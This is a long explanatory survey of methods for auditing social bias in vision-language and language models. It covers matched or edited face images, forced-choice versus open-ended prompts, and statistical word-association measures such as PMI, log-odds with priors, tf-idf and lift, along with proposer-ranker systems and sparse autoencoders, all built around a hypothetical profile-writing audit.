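Cropping removes most of the surroundings. *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired tightly cropped photos of real faces side by side. The two people in each pair were the same age and differed in either gender or race, but not both. The model had to locate "the nurse" or "the pilot" in the picture, with no uniform or room to guide it. But the two faces still belong to different people, who may differ in expression or attractiveness. Cropped faces also can't be used to test how an assistant describes people mending bicycles.

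In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues measured how well the surroundings in a photo predict the person's gender. They trained classifiers on photos from four widely used benchmarks, with equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time. Each classifier used a single feature, such as the list of objects in the photo or the background with the person blacked out.

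They then altered each feature slightly and measured gender bias again in six vision-language models. The models answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?", and the bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. If $B$ is the score on the original photos and $B'$ the score on the altered ones, the shift is

$$\Delta = 100\times\left|\frac{B-B'}{B}\right|$$

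Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 12% of men and 10% of women. Blurring the images raises the rate for men to 13% and leaves the rate for women at 10%. The gap grows from two percentage points to three, a shift of 50%. The table lists the shifts for the mildest alteration across 19 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Feature | Gender guessed correctly from it alone | Mildest alteration | Median shift | Largest shift |
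|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71% to 81% | black out 10% of objects | 19% | 49% |
| Background | 58% to 66% | weak blur | 20% | 175% |
| Colour | 56% to 68% | small change of hue | 3% | 23% |
| Lighting | 50% to 60% | small change of brightness | 2% | 6% |

None of these alterations made it harder for people to recognise the person's gender. Lighting, the poorest guide to gender, had the least effect on the bias score. The alterations also changed which models looked fairest. On one benchmark, removing some objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

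The largest percentages call for some caution because a small gap can easily double. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps under half a percentage point, but a gap that grew from 1 point to 2.75 would still count as a 175% shift. They conclude that the benchmarks measure responses to these incidental features rather than gender bias. Their experiments support the weaker claim that these features account for an unknown part of the measured gap, and gender may still account for the rest.

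They recommend reporting the average shift next to the bias score. By their reasoning, a model with a bias score of 0.05 and an average shift of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. They also suggest combining the two figures as $B(1+\alpha\Delta)$, where $B$ is the bias score, $\Delta$ is the average shift as a fraction, and $\alpha$ is a weight that the auditor chooses. In their example, the first model gets the lower, better combined score only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2, so the two separate figures are more informative than the combined one.

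### Pictures generated to match

Counterfactual images show different groups with the same objects and background, so the surroundings can't favour one group. The large audit of 57 million responses used a set of these images from *SocialCounterfactuals*. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) made the set with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, starting from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". They combined 260 occupations with four openings and pairs of attributes (race, gender and physical characteristics) to produce 54,080 captions in 3,120 sets.

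Changing two words in a prompt usually changes the whole picture, including the room and the pose. To prevent this, Howard and colleagues used the Prompt-to-Prompt technique. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, "cross-attention maps" determine which words influence which parts of the picture. Two prompts that share these maps produce pictures with much the same layout. Sharing the maps for more of the steps makes the pictures more alike but limits how much the person can change. The best amount of sharing varies by prompt, so the team made 100 versions of every set with different amounts, 5,408,000 images in all, and discarded the poor ones.

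Much of the filtering used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP checked that each picture fitted its caption, the pictures in a set resembled each other and the intended attributes were recognisable. A separate filter removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. In a manual check of race and gender sets, 90.8% of images fitted their captions before the last CLIP filter and 97.5% after it.

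Filtering left 170,832 images in 13,824 sets. About 7.6% of the candidate sets that varied race and gender passed, but only 0.8% of those that varied race and physical characteristics did. Each set in the latter group has 30 images, and a single bad image can disqualify the whole set.

The filtering favours people whose group CLIP can easily recognise, so the set probably contains too few people with ambiguous or less typical features. Many vision-language models also encode images with CLIP or something like it, so they may detect the cues in this set more easily than those in a user's photo.

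Fraser and Kiritchenko chose their pictures by hand for *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked the image generator Midjourney for a scene, such as a person cooking dinner, then used its "variation" command to produce similar pictures of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They repeated this until all four matched. The dataset, PAIRS, has 200 images of 50 scenes. Of these scenes, 20 show a person who could have either of two jobs, such as doctor or nurse, 20 show daily life, and 10 show a person who could be doing something either innocent or criminal.

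Even these pictures differ in small details. Fraser and Kiritchenko accepted differences that a human viewer would consider irrelevant, and argued that it is also a problem if such details make a model more biased. Such a model does have a fault, but the audit's explanation of the bias would still be wrong. The results of Hirota and colleagues suggest this is a real risk, especially for objects and backgrounds.

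Generated image sets can also reflect the generator's stereotypes. A text-to-image model may make one group smile more or dress more formally, and an auditor would then be measuring the biases of two models at once.

### Real photographs with edited faces

Editing only the face in a real photo preserves the scene and leaves less for an image generator to invent. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, uses this method. They chose eight photos for each of six occupations and had a Gemini image model produce ten versions of every photo, covering five races and two genders. They gave the model the same instructions each time, changing only the name of the group, and asked it to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression and approximate age, and to avoid caricature. Hair and accessories could change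 only where the new face would otherwise look wrong. The edited images form a dataset called FOCUS.

Chen and colleagues checked what the editor had actually changed:

- In a typical image, the face changed about eight times as much as the rest of the picture.
- GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked.
- In 12.1% of images, the expression differed from the usual one for that photo, for instance a serious face where most versions smiled. Leaving these out hardly altered which groups the models preferred to approach in the street.
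- Some edits put a woman's face on a man's body, or the reverse. The gender gap in estimated salary was about a third larger in these images (0.148) than in images where face and body matched (0.112). The mismatch therefore exaggerated the gap but did not create it.

A second image editor, from OpenAI, gave less reassuring results. The team repeated the multiple-choice questions on 120 images from each editor and checked whether the differences between groups pointed the same way. Testing three models on two questions, for both race and gender, gave 12 comparisons. In five of them, the direction agreed only half the time, no better than chance. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the overall amount of disparity was similar with both editors. The test had only two photos per occupation, so chance may explain much of the disagreement, but a claim about which group a model favours should not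 rest on results from one editor.

FOCUS also allows a direct comparison with the ordinary photos in VisBias. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which shows how far one group's answers depart from everyone's answers. If $p_g(o)$ is the share of answers about group $g$ that choose option $o$, $p(o)$ is the share among all answers, and $m$ is the average of the two distributions, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\,\|\,p)=\tfrac12\sum_o p_g(o)\ln\frac{p_g(o)}{m(o)}+\tfrac12\sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{p(o)}{m(o)}$$

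It is 0 when the group gets the same mix of answers as everyone else. If the model chooses one of two options 60% of the time for a group and 50% of the time overall, the value is about 0.005.

Uncontrolled photos can exaggerate a difference between groups or mask one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed salaries, the divergence for Black people was 19.4 thousandths with the uncontrolled VisBias photos and 3.9 with FOCUS. For Middle Eastern people it was 25.8 with VisBias and 2.1 with FOCUS. Part of this drop may come from the occupations, since VisBias includes basketball players and firefighters and FOCUS does not. For guesses about education, however, the divergence for Black people was higher with FOCUS (4.9) than with VisBias (2.5).

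The method's main limitation is coverage, since FOCUS has 48 source photos, all of people at work. Edited faces may also look slightly artificial.

### Can an edit change somebody's race?

Testing with matched images assumes that an editor can change someone's race or gender without changing anything else about them. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann disputes this. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises the argument that such comparisons reduce race to signs such as skin colour. If race is a social position that depends on how people and institutions treat those who have these signs, darkening a white man's skin in a photo does not show what his life would be like if he were Black.

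An auditor also has to decide what to hold constant. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem with the gender pay gap. The gap is easy to measure, but the effect of gender on pay is hard to isolate, because many factors affect pay and it is unclear which of them are themselves gendered. Comparing women and men in the same occupation, for instance, would leave out any effect that gender has on pay through choice of occupation. Similarly, holding clothes constant across photos removes one way people express gender.

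Kasirzadeh and Smart go further in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). They review work in philosophy and social science and conclude that social categories often may not admit this kind of manipulation at all. A test that assumes they do can require an incoherent theory of what the categories are, and can mislead people who rely on it in high-stakes decisions. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not reject every use of counterfactuals, but they propose assumptions that people should check before using one to protect a group.

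Fraser and Kiritchenko agree that race and gender are social constructs and that nobody can read them reliably from appearance. Their matched images vary visual cues that would lead an average viewer to perceive a certain race or gender, and they claim only to measure how a model responds to those cues. Howard and colleagues, who also use matched images, likewise refer only to "perceived" race and gender.

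The audit avoids the charge of incoherence because a vision-language model receives a photo, which an editor can change, so auditors don't need to imagine the same man living another life. The issue came up in practice for Chen and colleagues, whose forced-choice prompt first described the two images as "the SAME person in two versions". They tested two other wordings, including one that called them two different people, and changing the wording reversed fewer than 3% of the choices.

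A test that changes only the face in a photo leaves out other cues that a model may associate with a group, such as how people in it dress, pose and furnish their homes. An assistant could pass the test and still write different profiles for people from different groups when given their own photos.

An auditor also has to decide which cues represent a group. In VisBias, "hijab" was among the words most typical of Middle Eastern people for all six models that wrote descriptions. If the auditor adds a headscarf to the edited images of Middle Eastern women, the audit tests responses to religion and race together. If the auditor leaves it out, the audit provides little evidence about how the assistant describes women who wear headscarves.

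### Direct questions

The most direct prompt is a forced choice. For each photo in FOCUS, Chen and colleagues showed models every possible pair of the ten versions and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated and which the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model picked the same person both times. They discarded 19% of the comparisons, and 35% of those about asking for directions, because the model chose inconsistently or refused to answer.

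For each pair of groups, such as Asian women and white men, the team calculated how often the model chose one over the other. The table shows the share of pairs in which the model chose one group more than 90% of the time.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns more? | 71% | 79% | 63% | 59% |
| Who is better educated? | 68% | 74% | 1% | 16% |
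| Whom would you approach? | 7% | 3% | 21% | 28% |

The models chose men as the higher earners and women as the people to approach. These results look extreme partly because, in a forced choice, even a slight preference can decide every answer. A model that estimates one man's income at $1,000 more than another's can pick him every time. The prompt also included an instruction to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. The answers therefore show which stereotypes a model has learned, but are weaker evidence that it would apply them when writing a profile.

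A model can also judge one person at a time by choosing from a list or giving a number. In this format, the models placed men in higher salary brackets than women. GPT-5 tended to give women the higher level of education, although it had tended to favour men on education in the forced choice. The images were the same, so the reversal must come from the format or the wording. DeepSeek-VL2 showed almost no differences, but it often gave the same answer whoever was in the picture, so a small gap does not always mean that a model is free of stereotypes.

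The differences shrank further when the model had relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues gave models a portrait, an occupation and a short biography, and asked for a salary in dollars. Across 24,000 combinations of portrait and biography, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant overall effect on GPT-5's recommendations, although race had a significant effect among doctors. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed no significant overall effect of either, while Llama 3.2 showed a clear effect of race. Pooling occupations can hide effects that run in opposite directions, so these results don't prove equal treatment. They do show that a model can almost always rank groups in the same order in one task and have no consistent preference in another.

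### Descriptions, stories and forms

Direct questions also signal that a prompt may be a bias test. Huang and colleagues compared such questions with tasks in which the model appears only to be helping a user. When asked to choose a person's income, education, politics or religion from a list, GPT-4V refused 99.7% of the time, GPT-4o 100% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 98.8%. The study counts refusals as unbiased.

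In a second direct test, the models were asked whether one person earned more, or was better educated, than another in the same occupation, and then asked again with the two people swapped. A model that answered "no" both times had treated the two as equal. GPT-4o never ranked one person above the other, while Gemini did so in 7.1% of the income comparisons and 1.4% of the education comparisons.

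However, all these models did describe the photos. Each wrote 11,200 descriptions, and "doctor" appeared disproportionately in descriptions of men and "nurse" in descriptions of women. The set has equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so the choice of photos can't explain this imbalance, as it probably does for "pasta". The direct tests had revealed nothing about GPT-4o, but 11.7 of every thousand words in its descriptions of women came from a published list of stereotypes about women. The figure was 8.3 for Black people and 5.0 for white people, each measured with that group's own list. Because the lists differ, these rates can't show which group a model stereotypes most, but they do show that refusing the question did not remove the associations.

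Stories leave a model even more freedom. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked four models direct questions about the ten possibly criminal scenes, for example whether a person at a window was a homeowner or a burglar. The answers did not differ significantly between Black and white people. They then used six open prompts, including requests for a description, a story and a first-person account of the character's thoughts, and found clear biases against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes.

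One scene showed a person in an orange prison jumpsuit. All four models associated the Black man with crime or prison, but none made that association for the white woman. One model described her as feeling "comfortable and confident in my orange suit". In other scenes, the model mPLUG-Owl described guns that were not there, but only when the person was Black.

The evidence is thin, because each scene has only one picture per group and each model answered each prompt only three times. It also includes a counterexample, in which MiniGPT-4 described only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. Stories also have no obviously correct answer. A fair model should not guess a person's job from their race, but Fraser and Kiritchenko doubt that stories about different people should be so alike that nobody could tell which picture they describe.

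Form completion falls between a direct question and a story. Huang and colleagues gave three models a personal information form with 20 fields, such as age, religion, occupation and hobbies. They filled five fields with random entries and had the model guess the rest. They counted an association as strong if a particular value in one field greatly changed the answers in another. They found 370 strong associations. Some are harmless, such as the link between being under 18 and being single, so the team asked people to rate how socially biased each one was. The raters judged most to be biased. For example, all three models tied particular ethnic groups to particular religions.

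Huang and colleagues conclude that social biases are stronger in this task than in the direct questions, but the comparison is uncertain because the two kinds of task use different measures. The form results also rest on only 400 forms per model. Some values appeared in very few of these, and the team excluded a case only if it had a single example, so two forms that happened to agree could produce a strong association. The form tested associations between words and contained no photo of a person, so an audit of responses to faces would need to attach one.

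Direct questions can reveal a great deal when a model answers them. LLaVA 1.6 did not refuse them, and its answers linked religion to race closely, with a divergence of 0.195 for Asian people. But the indirect tasks also get answers from models that refuse direct questions, and they resemble what users ask for.

### The images and prompt of the audit

For the hypothetical audit, the team starts with 1,000 real photos, each showing one person in an everyday scene. Real photos are closest to what users will upload, and varied scenes make it less likely that a few unusual ones will determine the result. Half the original photos show women and half show men, so that mismatches between face and body affect both genders.

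The ten groups are Asian, Black, Latino and white women and men of about thirty, and white women and men of about seventy. With these groups, the team can compare races at one age and ages within one race. The team leaves out other combinations of race and age to keep the number of versions manageable.

An image-editing model produces all ten versions of each scene, including the one that matches the original person, because otherwise signs of editing would appear only in the other nine. The editing model may change the face, hair and other visible skin, since a seventy-year-old face above thirty-year-old hands would look wrong to a viewer and might affect the assistant's response. Everything else, including the clothes and the bicycle, stays the same. The team uses one editing model for 500 scenes and another for the remaining 500, and will be wary of any pattern that appears with only one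 of them.

People who don't know the purpose of the audit then record the perceived group in each image and rate expression and attractiveness. If one version of a scene fails this check, the team replaces the whole scene, so that every group still appears in the same 1,000 scenes. The team uses human viewers instead of CLIP because the audit concerns what people perceive, and because CLIP might reject less typical faces. For 100 of the scenes, the team also blurs the background and shifts the colours slightly, and will report how much the results change.

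The prompt, "Write a short profile of the person in this photo," is the request that the assistant's users make. It contains no mention of a group or request for a rating, and the assistant is free to write about skill, kindness or the bicycle.

The team puts each image into a new conversation, since an assistant that saw all ten versions together might notice the test or compare the people. The team uses the same sampling settings that users get. The prompt specifies no length beyond "short", because the team wants to be able to detect whether one group consistently gets shorter profiles.

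## Finding unlisted patterns in a body of answers

The team in the hypothetical audit now has 10,000 profiles to search for unlisted patterns. The simplest method is to count the words and pick out those that appear unusually often for one group. Other methods compare the facts a model states about people, ask a language model to suggest differences, or break each text into recognisable features. All these methods produce candidate patterns, which the team still has to test.

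### Counting words

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind the word lists of Howard and colleagues, has a simple formula. If $P(w)$ is the share of all profiles that contain the word $w$, and $P(w\mid g)$ is the share among the profiles of group $g$, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,g)=\log_2\frac{P(w\mid g)}{P(w)}$$

The score is 0 when the word appears for the group at the usual rate, and it rises by 1 each time the rate doubles.

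Suppose "jazz" appears in 50 of the 10,000 profiles, and 20 of those 50 describe the Black man of about thirty. His 1,000 profiles are a tenth of the total, so if the word were spread evenly, it would appear in five of them. The actual count is four times that, so the score is $\log_2 4 = 2$.

Suppose "luthier", a maker of stringed instruments, appears in only one profile, again one describing the Black man. An even spread would give him 0.1 uses, and he has 1, so the score is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3. That single profile is enough to rank "luthier" above "jazz". Every word that appears only once gets the same score for the group it appears in. A collection of this size would contain many such words, and they would fill the top of all ten lists.

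Howard and colleagues used a variant that compares a group with all the other groups rather than the whole collection. "Jazz" scores about 2.6 on this measure because it is six times as common for the Black man as for everyone else, while "luthier" has an infinite score. To exclude words like "luthier", they discarded any that occurred fewer than ten times for the group, or fewer than three times in the smaller GPT-4o sample. They also dropped words that scored below 1.

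Requiring a minimum count removes the worst cases, but the rarest words that qualify still tend to have the most extreme scores. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) make this argument in *Fightin' Words*, a paper on finding the words that distinguish two political parties, using a published list of the baby names that best signal highly educated parents. The list included only names with at least ten bearers, and the names at the top, such as Lucienne and Dov, probably had ten or not many more.

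The minimum score can exclude common words whose frequency differs only slightly between groups. Suppose "kind" appears in 180 profiles of the older white man and in 120 profiles of each other group. The ratio is 1.5 and the score in Howard and colleagues' variant is about 0.6, so their cut-off would discard it. An auditor who wants to find such differences needs another way to rank words.

### Allowing for chance

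Monroe and colleagues tried several ways of ranking the words in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, words such as "the" and "to" ranked highest, because the rates of very common words vary most in absolute terms. Ratios gave too much weight to rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for the less informative "April" they were 7.4 times. Deleting common words in advance works poorly because a standard list of words to ignore includes "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

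Their solution combines a log-odds ratio with a prior. The prior works like a quantity of imaginary text with an ordinary mix of words, added to both sides before the comparison. Let $y_w^g$ be the number of times $w$ occurs in the group's text and $n^g$ the number of words in that text, with $y_w^r$ and $n^r$ for the rest of the collection. If the imaginary text contains $\alpha_0$ words, of which $\alpha_w$ are $w$, the difference is

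$$\delta_w=\ln\frac{y_w^g+\alpha_w}{n^g+\alpha_0-y_w^g-\alpha_w}-\ln\frac{y_w^r+\alpha_w}{n^r+\alpha_0-y_w^r-\alpha_w}$$

The second step is to divide this difference by its approximate standard error:

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^g+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^r+\alpha_w}}}$$

The imaginary text pulls every difference towards zero and prevents infinite scores. Dividing by the standard error then ranks rare words lower, because a difference based on one or two uses is very uncertain.

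The next table shows both measures for four words in the audit, as if all four concerned the same group. Each profile is assumed to have 60 words and to use a given word at most once. The imaginary text has 60,000 words, with the same mix as the whole collection.

| Word | Uses for this group | Uses for the other nine | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jazz | 20 | 30 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| saxophonist | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
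| kind | 180 | 1,080 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| luthier | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

PMI ranks "luthier" equal to "saxophonist" and puts "kind" last. When the score uses the prior and the standard error, "jazz" ranks first, "kind" is well above the conventional cut-off of 1.96, and "luthier" is below it. A vocabulary of several thousand words would still produce many values above 1.96 by chance, so the auditor also needs to correct for multiple tests.

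In the Senate speeches, a prior based on the senators' usual vocabulary removed "the", "you" and "not" from the top Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues also tried a stricter prior that sets weak differences to exactly zero. On speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where nobody would expect the parties to differ, the stricter prior left very few words, all with very small differences.

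The same calculation works for phrases, so the audit can find ones like "never minds giving up an afternoon", in which no single word suggests a stereotype.

### Praise that a list misses

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) applied the log-odds method to stereotypes. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The descriptions covered 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender, with non-binary as one of the genders. The study treated white people and men as the defaults that English leaves unmarked. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if its $z$ was above 1.96 in comparisons with both white people and men.

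Most of the distinctive words were flattering:

- "strength", "resilience" and "crown" for Black women
- "petite", "delicate" and "silky" for Asian women
- "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curvaceous" for Latina women

A standard sentiment tool rated none of the top words as negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still do harm. They say the image of the strong Black woman, for instance, makes hardship seem normal.

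The study also shows how a fixed list can mislead. When Cheng and colleagues counted words from a published list of stereotypes about Black people, GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more of them than its descriptions of Black people. The model used "tall" and "athletic" for both groups, and the harsher words on the list never appeared. Someone relying only on the list might have concluded that GPT-3.5 did not stereotype Black people, and would have missed "resilience".

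Their method requires the auditor to choose the default groups in advance. The hypothetical audit avoids this by comparing each group with the other nine. Their prompts also named the group, so many of the distinctive words, such as "her" and "African", only repeated the prompt. Photos cause a similar problem. "Grey-haired" will probably rank high for the older man because his hair is grey, so the auditor has to ignore such words and look for ones that the picture doesn't justify.

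A model judge can shorten this reading but may discard too many relevant words. Howard and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was better to be over-sensitive than to miss a stereotypical word, but in their manual check of 300 words, it selected only 29% of those that human annotators considered stereotypical or offensive. Auditors should read at least the top of each list themselves.

### Searching across hundreds of groups

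*Marked Personas* starts from 15 groups, while *BiasDora* (Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) starts from about 400 descriptions of people. The descriptions, such as "old person", "trash collector" and "pierced person", cover nine dimensions, including disability, religion and social class. They come from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of known stereotypes, but the researchers took only the descriptions and did not specify in advance which associations to look for.

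They collected associations through three kinds of task:

1. In word completion, GPT-4o and Llama 3 filled in sentences such as "This pierced person is a t_". Each model did this ten times for every letter of the alphabet, in five sentence patterns.
2. In image generation, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion made ten pictures for each description. A vision-language model then described the pictures as factually as possible, which turned them into text.
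3. In image description, GPT-4o and LLaVA gave subjective descriptions of the generated pictures. Raj and colleagues removed any association that the factual descriptions already contained, so that they would not blame the describing model for something in the picture.

Next, they scored each pair of description and word with tf-idf, a measure from document search. It multiplies the number of times the word appears with the description by a weight that is larger when the word appears with few other descriptions. In a common version, if $d_w$ is the share of descriptions with which $w$ appears at least once, then

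$$\text{tf-idf}(d,w)=\text{count}(d,w)\times\ln\frac{1}{d_w}$$

Suppose "gothic" and "tall" each appear six times with "pierced person". If "gothic" appears with 4 of the 400 descriptions, its score is $6\ln 100$, or about 27.6. If "tall" appears with 200 of them, its score is $6\ln 2$, or about 4.2.

This works tolerably with 400 descriptions but would fail with the audit's ten groups. "Kind" appears for every group, so $d_w$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 0 whether the word appears 180 or 800 times for the older man. Monroe and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied tf-idf to two political parties.

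Raj and colleagues then filtered the pairs by score and kept those that passed a significance test corrected for multiple tests. They measured sentiment and toxicity, and had GPT-4o rate how problematic each association was from 1 to 5. The rating picked up associations that sentiment and toxicity scores tend to miss, such as English people with tea and Mexicans with sombreros.

Many of the other associations were unlikely to be on anyone's list of stereotypes. In word completion, GPT-4o linked Italians and Colombians with "kidnapper", and overeducated people with "narcissistic". Generated images linked gang members with graffiti and obese people with benches. Image descriptions linked blind people with "despair" and students with "broke".

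The word-completion results need careful interpretation because the models had to supply a word for every letter. GPT-4o gave "xenophobic" and "zealous" for many different descriptions. Raj and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of varied vocabulary, but few words for people begin with x or z. The letter k may also partly explain "kidnapper", but not why the word stood out for Italians and Colombians, since every nationality got the same letters. Even so, a model that produces "kidnapper" when it has to fill a blank may never call anyone a kidnapper when it writes profiles.

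Raj and colleagues identify several limitations of their method. It can't tell whether "black" refers to race or clothes in "lawyer–black" and "rock star–black". Its significance filter may remove harmful associations because they are rare. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, may have biases that affect its ratings. They also focused on negative associations, although they acknowledge that positive ones can reinforce stereotypes.

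Matched photos help with the first of these errors. If the cyclist wears the same black jacket in all ten versions of a scene, the jacket alone can't make "black" more common for one group. Reading the sentences around the word should resolve most of the remaining cases.

### Comparing facts instead of words

A word count treats "grew up on a farm" and "learned to milk cows before school" as unrelated, though both describe a rural childhood. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by extracting facts from stories before counting.

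The study covered 23 recent text models from ten providers in ten languages. Each prompt was a request for a story of about 200 words that revealed details of the main character's background. It specified one attribute of the character, such as a religion or a level of education, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. With 79 attribute values, this gave 2,844 stories per model in each language and about 650,000 in all. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

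Three smaller language models then read every story and recorded 19 attributes of the character, including age, occupation, income and housing, from a fixed set of options. The software kept the majority answer, or recorded "unknown" if the models disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence. In a manual check of 30 English and French stories, the result contradicted the human reader for 4.8% of attributes. For another 8.7%, it was "unknown" where the human reader had inferred an answer.

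To find associations, Le Jeune and colleagues used a ratio called lift:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the attribute that the prompt specified and $b$ is one that the model added. If 6% of immigrant characters have a cleaning job and 2% of all characters do, the lift is 3. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the same ratio, so both measures are biased towards rare outcomes. Le Jeune and colleagues guarded against this with significance tests and kept only associations with a lift of at least 2.

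They found 1,580 associations. Many were harmless, such as the link between being over 65 and being retired. British raters judged about 15% of the associations to reinforce a harmful stereotype, and each model produced between 20 and 45 of these. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 tended to give Jewish characters jobs in finance. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.7% on BBQ, the set of written questions that VoiceBBQ is based on, produced harmful associations in its stories.

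Many associations depended on the language. About half of the harmful associations, counted by occurrence, were ones that a model produced in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models characterised Latin American immigrants as less educated, while they linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

The models also had many harmful associations in common. The proportion found in at least half of the models is 25% in the main text but 20% in an appendix. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared training data and similar alignment methods, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

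The search can only find patterns among its 79 attribute values. It could find that a model portrays old people as poor, but not that it portrays them as kind, because kindness is not among the attributes. It also gives little information about attributes that stories rarely mention. The extractors usually recorded "unknown" for whether a character was transgender, so the small number of associations found for that attribute is not evidence of fair treatment.

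The minimum lift can also make the method miss large differences in common traits. If half of all characters are married, a group's lift for marriage can reach 2 only if every character in that group is married, so the method would discard a rise from 50% to 80%.

An auditor who used photos instead of text prompts could vary fewer attributes, because a face can't show that somebody is Jewish or an immigrant. The model would also have to recognise the group from the picture, and its mistakes would weaken any association. The extractors would need to separate what the photo shows, such as a bicycle, from what the model added, such as a career in teaching. Matched scenes make this easier. StereoTales asked for background details, while the assistant in the audit writes a short profile and may omit most of the 19 attributes.

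### Asking a language model to propose differences

Some patterns don't consist of particular words or facts about a person. For example, a set of profiles might praise people for helping others when the scene shows a technical task. Researchers can use a language model to describe a possible pattern like this in a sentence, then check the description against all the texts.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built a system of this kind, VisDiff, for pictures. They adapted it from D3 and D5, two earlier methods that compare collections of text. VisDiff writes captions for 20 random images from each of two sets and asks GPT-4 to propose differences between the two groups of captions. It repeats this with new samples and pools the proposals. A second component, the ranker, then tests each proposal on every image. If $v(x,y)$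 measures how well statement $y$ fits item $x$, the basic score is the difference between the averages for sets $A$ and $B$:

$$s_y=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in A}v(x,y)-\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in B}v(x,y)$$

GPT-4 can propose unexpected differences, but it works from only a few captions, so some of those differences may be accidents of the sample. The ranker, which cannot generate new proposals, scores each one across the whole collection, and VisDiff drops those that fail a significance test.

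Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains versus people meditating there, its first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five answers was right 80% of the time. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) improved on VisDiff's results at almost every level of difficulty by giving the proposer a fuller description of each set.

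The ranker's scoring method made a large difference. VisDiff uses CLIP, which gives graded scores. When Dunlap and colleagues instead had a language model read the captions and answer yes or no, first-answer accuracy on the hardest pairs fell from 61% to 31%. That model was small and dated from 2023, so a current one would probably do better, but an auditor might still prefer graded scores.

In the hypothetical audit, the two sets could be the profiles of the younger white man and those of the older one. A model judge would replace CLIP and score how well each proposal fits each of the 2,000 profiles. The proposer should receive the sets labeled only A and B, with words such as "elderly" removed, because a language model that can identify the groups may suggest familiar stereotypes instead of comparing the texts.

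Even so, a proposer given 20 profiles from each group can miss the difference in words for kindness, just as a human reader can. In over a fifth of such samples, the younger man's profiles would contain more of these words. Repeating the step with many samples gives the proposer more chances to suggest kindness, and the full count would then confirm or reject the suggestion. But the benchmark's 61% is probably too high for differences this small, because the differences in the benchmark apply to nearly every image in a set.

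### Breaking texts into features

A sparse autoencoder looks for ideas in the numbers that a language model computes as it reads. For each token, the model produces a list of numbers $x$ that represents the token in its context. These numbers are hard to interpret individually. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, the autoencoder converts them into a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

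$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}h+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

The function $\sigma$ is often chosen to replace negative numbers with zero. The first term of the training formula penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in $h$. When few entries are nonzero, each one tends to represent a single recognisable idea, called a feature. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but loses more of the original information.

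Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature is active on tokens related to sports statistics. Their tool shows passages that activate a feature and lets users enter their own text to see whether it also activates the feature.

In the audit, the team could record which features are active in each profile and compare their frequency across groups, as it does with words. One feature might respond to people giving up time for others, whether the profile mentions a free afternoon, a neighbour or a lift to the station. That feature could reveal a difference between groups even if none of those phrases is common enough to stand out alone. This method uses every profile from the start, rather than relying on a model to propose differences from 20 examples.

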